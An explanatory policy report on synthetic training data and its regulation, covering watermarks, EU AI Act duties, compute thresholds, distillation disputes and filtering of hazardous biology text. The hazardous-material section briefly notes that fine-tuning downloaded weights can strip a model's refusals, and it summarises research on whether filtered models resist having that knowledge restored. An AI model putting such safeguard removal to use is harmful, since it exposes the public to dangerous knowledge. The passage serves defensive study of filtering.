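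A text watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the favoured halves, give or take 7. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, the count is 140. The excess of 40 is almost six times the usual variation of 7, so a program with the key can be nearly certain that the text came from the model. A short sentence has too few tokens for the test, and another model can erase the pattern by rewriting the passage. Developers who rewrite web pages for pretraining would therefore erase many watermarks by accident.

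Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required AI output to be marked since 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR says this includes signals, such as watermarks or metadata, that show when AI has generated or altered content. Developers must also make sure users know when they are dealing with an AI. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The duty now covers both old and new systems. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but that delay doesn't affect marking.

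### How much of the web is AI-written

Marks on new text can't identify the AI-written pages already online. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how many there are in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center. They ran 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026 through Open Pangram, a program that looks for patterns typical of AI writing.

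In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, over a third did.

| Type of domain | Second half of 2022 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The program flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, when little AI writing was online, so most of those were probably mistakes. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human pages, about one in eleven of the pages it flagged in July 2026 was human-written. Mistakes make up a larger share of flagged pages where AI writing is rare. On .edu sites, the share of pages flagged before ChatGPT was about half the current share, so a developer that deleted every flagged page might remove as many human pages as AI ones. That estimate is rough because the 2026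 sample included only about 16 flagged .edu pages. The Pew Research Center notes that sites with paywalls are also probably underrepresented.

If the flagged pages contain a tenth of the effective stock of text, removing them all would make the exhaustion date only about six weeks earlier. New text is a bigger concern. In Turgeman and Tirer's model of a mixed web, new data stays about as useful as purely human data as long as less than half of it is AI-generated. A one-third share is still below that level, but the AI-written share of .com pages has doubled in about 18 months.

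### Two reasons to mark AI text

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content can help developers keep AI text out of their training data, which reduces the risk of model collapse. It can also help readers avoid being deceived by a fake photograph or an invented eyewitness. These two uses depend on human data in different ways.

Marks that separate human pages from generated ones help protect training data only while developers need human text. This use depends partly on scarcity, because developers would hardly need the marks if they could easily get plenty of text known to be human, such as archives from before ChatGPT. If they didn't need human text, they would still want to know which pages were accurate, but authorship is a poor guide to accuracy. For example, a generated proof that Lean has checked is better training data than a careless human one.

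The need to mark AI-generated content to prevent deception doesn't depend on the model's training data. A forged recording of a politician misleads voters in the same way whether the model learned from human or synthetic recordings. Better synthetic data could even make marking more important for this purpose, if it leads to more convincing fakes.

Filtering training data and informing readers also call for different marks. A developer filtering billions of pages can tolerate missing some AI text, and most people who publish such text have no reason to hide it from crawlers. Someone who wants to deceive readers will remove the mark or use a model that doesn't add one. In that case, proof that a photograph is genuine, such as a signed record from the camera, helps readers more than the absence of an AI label.

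### Following data back through other models

A disclosure rule lets someone with a complaint trace a finished model back to the source of its data. This takes one step if the model was trained on human text. Synthetic data adds more steps, and the tracing can fail at any of them.

Suppose company A trains a model on novels, company B trains one on text from A's model, and company C trains one on stories from B's model. A novelist who reads C's training data summary finds B's model, and B's summary leads to A's. But if A released its model in 2024, it doesn't have to publish a summary until August 2027. If A is Chinese, it may never have published one, since the AI Accountability Lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. In either case, C could have complied with every rule and the novelist still wouldn't know whether A used their books. Lee objects that synthetic data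 may only move copyright infringement to an earlier stage, and the same objection applies to disclosure.

The same problem affects people who want a company to delete their personal data, and buyers who want to know whether a model learned much from speakers of their language. In each case, the company that sells the model can truthfully say that another model produced the training data.

Synthetic data can, however, be easier to document than web pages, whose authors and licences are often unknown. The developer chose the model, wrote the prompts and selected the source documents, so it could record all of this with a few lines of code. By this argument, synthetic data weakens accountability only because the law lets developers keep those records private.

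Proposals for tracing differ mainly in how much of the record they would make public. The EU template links each summary to the summaries of the models that supplied the data. A United Nations scientific panel wants to go much further, with "transparent data lineage that connects every generated claim back to reliable evidence", according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the California law. Such tracing might be possible for a fact in a rewritten encyclopedia article, but it is much harder for a general skill that a model picked up from millions of documents.

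Open Future's proposal for exact figures would make the EU's links more useful. If 40% of C's data came from B's model, and 30% of B's data came from A's, then

0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

so 12% of C's data goes back to A's model. The current template doesn't require these shares, so a reader can't distinguish 12% from a thousandth of 1%.

A data source's share of tokens doesn't measure its influence. Only about 0.1% of AlphaProof's proofs came from people, but the system couldn't have started without those proofs. A tracing rule that ignored small shares would leave out such data.

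Full records could also reveal how a company makes its data, which is the kind of trade secret xAI wants to protect. Regulators could request the full records in confidence while the public saw only the links and shares. The AI Office can already request information from developers, but it would need technical staff to follow a chain through several companies, and legal authority over companies that don't sell in the EU.

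### Which aims survive

None of the Commission's five purposes depends on human data being scarce. A copyright owner has the same interest in knowing that a developer copied their book whether or not the developer could easily have found another. Some of the purposes do depend on developers using human data. The table also includes three other aims of disclosure and marking.

| Aim | Depends on | As developers use more synthetic data |
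|---|---|---|
| Help copyright owners enforce their rights | Use | Harder without tracing |
| Help people control their personal data | Use | Harder without tracing |
| Check which languages and groups the data covers | Neither | Lists of websites reveal less |
| Let researchers study limits and risks | Neither | Methods of generating data matter more |
| Reveal who trained on whose model or users | Neither for models, use for user data | More important for models |
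| Check that developers removed dangerous material | Neither | They also have to check generated text |
| Keep AI text out of training data | Use, and partly scarcity | Less important if generated text works as well |
| Prevent deception | Neither | No less important |

Every aim would still apply as long as developers used some human data. If models needed none, the summaries of new models would eventually contain nothing relevant to copyright owners or people with privacy complaints, though both groups would still need the summaries of older models.

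Section 2.5 would then be the most important part of the EU template, but it is now one of the vaguest. The Commission can revise the template as technology develops. Removing the word "another" from the section would make clear that it covers self-play. Requiring developers to list the documents they gave a model to rewrite would put the recipe sites back in the summary.

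## Controls on compute, model outputs and hazardous data

Disclosure rules let developers train on almost anything, as long as they describe it. Other controls affect training more directly. A government can attach duties to large training runs or require developers to remove dangerous material from their training data, and an AI company can restrict who trains on its model's outputs. If developers can use compute to generate training data, some of these controls become stronger and others weaker.

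Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, made the original case for using data to control what the most advanced models can do. Most earlier work on training data was about harm to the people who wrote it or appear in it. Hausenloy and colleagues pointed out that developers depend on a chain of data suppliers and that a government could intervene at each link, for example by making vendors check who their customers are. Scarcity helps because a developer with no other source of data has to accept such conditions. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) went further and called data a more durable basis for governance than the size of a model or the compute used to train it.

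Hausenloy and colleagues also saw that their proposal is weakened because data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to generate. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy, 2025) adds that the supply chain disappears when one company generates the data, processes it and trains on it. Chips are easier to control. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that outsiders can detect and measure the compute used in a large training run, although they can't tell from this what data the developer used.

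### What counts towards a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

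None of these thresholds refers to human data, but generating synthetic data uses compute, which is what they measure. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate text for it. The model passes the EU threshold only if both amounts count, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers to include the compute used to generate synthetic training text in a model's training compute if they keep the text private, even if they later discard some of it. With 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a model with 100 billion parameters could generate 15 trillion tokens. A developer that trained on only a tenth of them would still have to count the compute for all 15 trillion.

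| Use of compute | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Failed experiments in generating data | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No |

The exemption for public data creates a loophole. If the developer in the example published its generated text, its total would fall back to 8 × 10²⁴. Few companies would give such a dataset to their rivals just to avoid these duties, but a company that already releases its data could use the exemption without losing anything.

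Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Reinforcement learning and data generation would push the total over it if together they used about 3% more. These figures are too rough to show whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵.

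Compute used to generate data doesn't count towards the lower EU threshold, because the Commission includes only compute that updates the model's parameters. California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but it doesn't mention generating data.

These differences hardly matter for the largest developers. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 50 times the main EU threshold and five times California's. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission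 can designate a model below it.

California and New York also reserve the main duties in their AI laws for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. How a developer makes its data doesn't affect the result of this test, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a startup with few customers could release a very capable model trained on another company's outputs.

Compute thresholds don't depend on whether human data is scarce or whether developers use it. Controls on the supply of chips could become more effective as developers generate more of their training data. Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating good data for a larger model might take about as much compute as training the model on it, so a developer short of chips would also be short of data. It could avoid the data shortage by using data generated on another company's chips.

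### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation adds little to the compute counted toward regulatory thresholds. Suppose a company collects 10 billion tokens of answers from a rival's model to train its own, and the rival's model uses a trillion parameters for each token. Generating those answers takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU threshold, and the compute that trained the rival's model doesn't count. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $150,000. Transformer reports that distillation can in effect multiply smaller companies' compute severalfold.

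If a stronger model's answers are the best training data available, controlling access to them matters more than controlling access to the web. It is also easier to organise, because only a few companies have the strongest models, whereas restricting access to the web would require millions of websites to block crawlers.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Their joint cybersecurity advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these companies broke the American companies' terms of use, partly by buying access through grey-market intermediaries that hid who the customers were. They describe distillation as the core of the six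 companies' strategy.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models too. Even if everyone uses the technique, these six companies may still have evaded restrictions on their access.

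Chen and Li also object that the agencies published no evidence. The advisory gives long lists of models and skills but no records an outsider could check, and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions of its models, but not for the original R1.

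Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. An unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

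The agencies put the total at billions of tokens, which is far too little to matter much in pretraining but could matter a great deal in post-training. Even 10 billion tokens would be only 0.03% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. At 5,000 tokens each, though, 10 billion tokens make two million worked answers. One Chinese team estimated that 100,000 good examples can bring a model to a high standard in one field. If so, two million could cover 20 fields. A developer could measure the effect by training the same model with and without the answers, but the accused companies have little reason to publish the result.

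### What contract terms can do

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. These terms let them close an account and sue the customer, which is probably enough to deter an American company with assets and a reputation to protect.

But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a customer posts a million answers online, someone who downloads them has usually made no agreement with the company whose model wrote them. The company can't easily rely on copyright either, because AI-written text usually has none in the United States. Suing a company in another country is slow, and when an intermediary resells access, the AI company may not know whom to sue. It also can't cut off access to a model it has already released for anyone to download and run, such as OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which is on the agencies' list for Moonshot.

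The agencies therefore also recommend technical measures. AI companies should look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. But an honest customer who is wrongly suspected will unknowingly pay for worse answers. No measure can fully solve the problem, because any answer useful enough to sell can also be used to train another model.

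Control over model outputs depends partly on the scarcity of expert work, not of web text. A developer that could easily get expert demonstrations in every field would need answers from a rival's model less, though it might still want them because they are cheap. Control over outputs doesn't depend on whether the model was trained on human data, since a model trained without any could still be worth copying.

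Better self-play would weaken controls on model outputs. A company that could generate and check its own programming tasks would need less help from a stronger model, as long as it had enough chips. To keep its lead, the United States would then have to rely more on chip controls and less on restricting access to its models' outputs.

### Removing hazardous material

Some scientific text, including some on sensitive biology, could help someone cause serious harm. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still contain the information, and anyone who can download its parameters can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want developers to filter hazardous text out of the training data, and want governments to require it.

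For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge, even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. But they could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

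Even an accurate filter removes a lot of harmless text. If one page in 10,000 is hazardous, a filter that catches 95% of hazardous pages but also flags 1% of the others would remove about 105 harmless pages for each hazardous one.

| | Pages in a billion | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 999.9 million | About 10 million | About 990 million |

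The developer loses about 105 harmless pages for every hazardous one it removes. This has almost no effect on the total supply, since losing 1% of the stock would bring the exhaustion date forward by about four days. The larger problem is that many of the lost pages are probably about ordinary biology and medicine. Synthetic lessons that the developer has checked could partly make up for this loss.

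Synthetic data can also undo the filtering of hazardous material. If the model that generates the data was trained on unfiltered text, it may reproduce what the developer removed. The same can happen when a developer distils a rival's model without knowing how the rival filtered its data. In these cases the developer has to screen generated text as well as web pages.

A generator trained only on filtered text is safer, but it may still deduce some of what was filtered out if it follows from ordinary textbooks. It can't recover the result of an unpredictable experiment this way. Stronger models will be better at such deductions, so results from a model with 6.9 billion parameters may overstate how well filtering works for the largest models.

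Filtering therefore depends on the dangerous knowledge being hard to regenerate, whether or not text in general is scarce. A developer with unlimited human text could filter it just as well, and even a developer that used no human data would need to check what its models had generated or discovered. Filtering should stay effective longest for knowledge that only laboratory work can supply, because repeating that work takes equipment, skill and time.

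Regulators enforcing a law that required filtering would need a way to find the developers it covered. *The Conscience Fallacy* recommends using compute and data controls together. A regulator that detected a large training run could then ask for the developer's filtering records. But *The Conscience Fallacy* warns that a fairly small model can match a larger one if its training data is specific enough. A specialised biology model could stay far below any compute threshold and still be dangerous, so regulators would also need to track who holds the most sensitive datasets.

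### National datasets

Governments also try to increase the supply of data. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated AI training datasets by 2028. According to Stan, the plan covers fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving and robotics. Chinese developers have little Chinese-language web text, and the owners of WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, don't share their data with outside developers. Some publishers have also begun to forbid AI training on their content.

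Computing power may make up for a shortage of general text, although Stan writes that a data shortage, unlike a chip shortage, has no hardware workaround. A model with 100 billion parameters could translate 10 trillion tokens of English into Chinese, which is more than the estimated raw stock of Chinese web text. Reading the originals and writing the translations would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two-fifths of the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro. The translations would help a model write fluent Chinese but teach it little about Chinese court rulings or local history. Producing them would also use chips that American export controls have made harder for China to get.

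If human text no longer limited pretraining, a national collection of ordinary Chinese writing would lose most of its value. Data from most of the fields in the plan would lose less, because it fills gaps in what the web covers. The web has few records of how a particular factory's machines fail or how patients in Chinese hospitals respond to treatment, and a model can't deduce this information from other text.

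If human-made tasks no longer limited post-training, China would gain less from collecting exercises and worked examples, especially in fields where a program can check the answers. Factory and hospital records would still be useful, since a model can't learn what happened to real patients by practising against itself.

If models needed no human data, the datasets would have no value for training. Developers and regulators could still use them to test whether a model correctly diagnoses patients whose outcomes doctors already know.

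A national dataset can also give a government the influence over developers that Hausenloy and colleagues hoped data would provide. For example, the government could open its hospital records only to companies that pass safety tests. This influence depends on scarcity, because a company that can buy similar records from private hospitals or generate a good substitute has no reason to accept the conditions.
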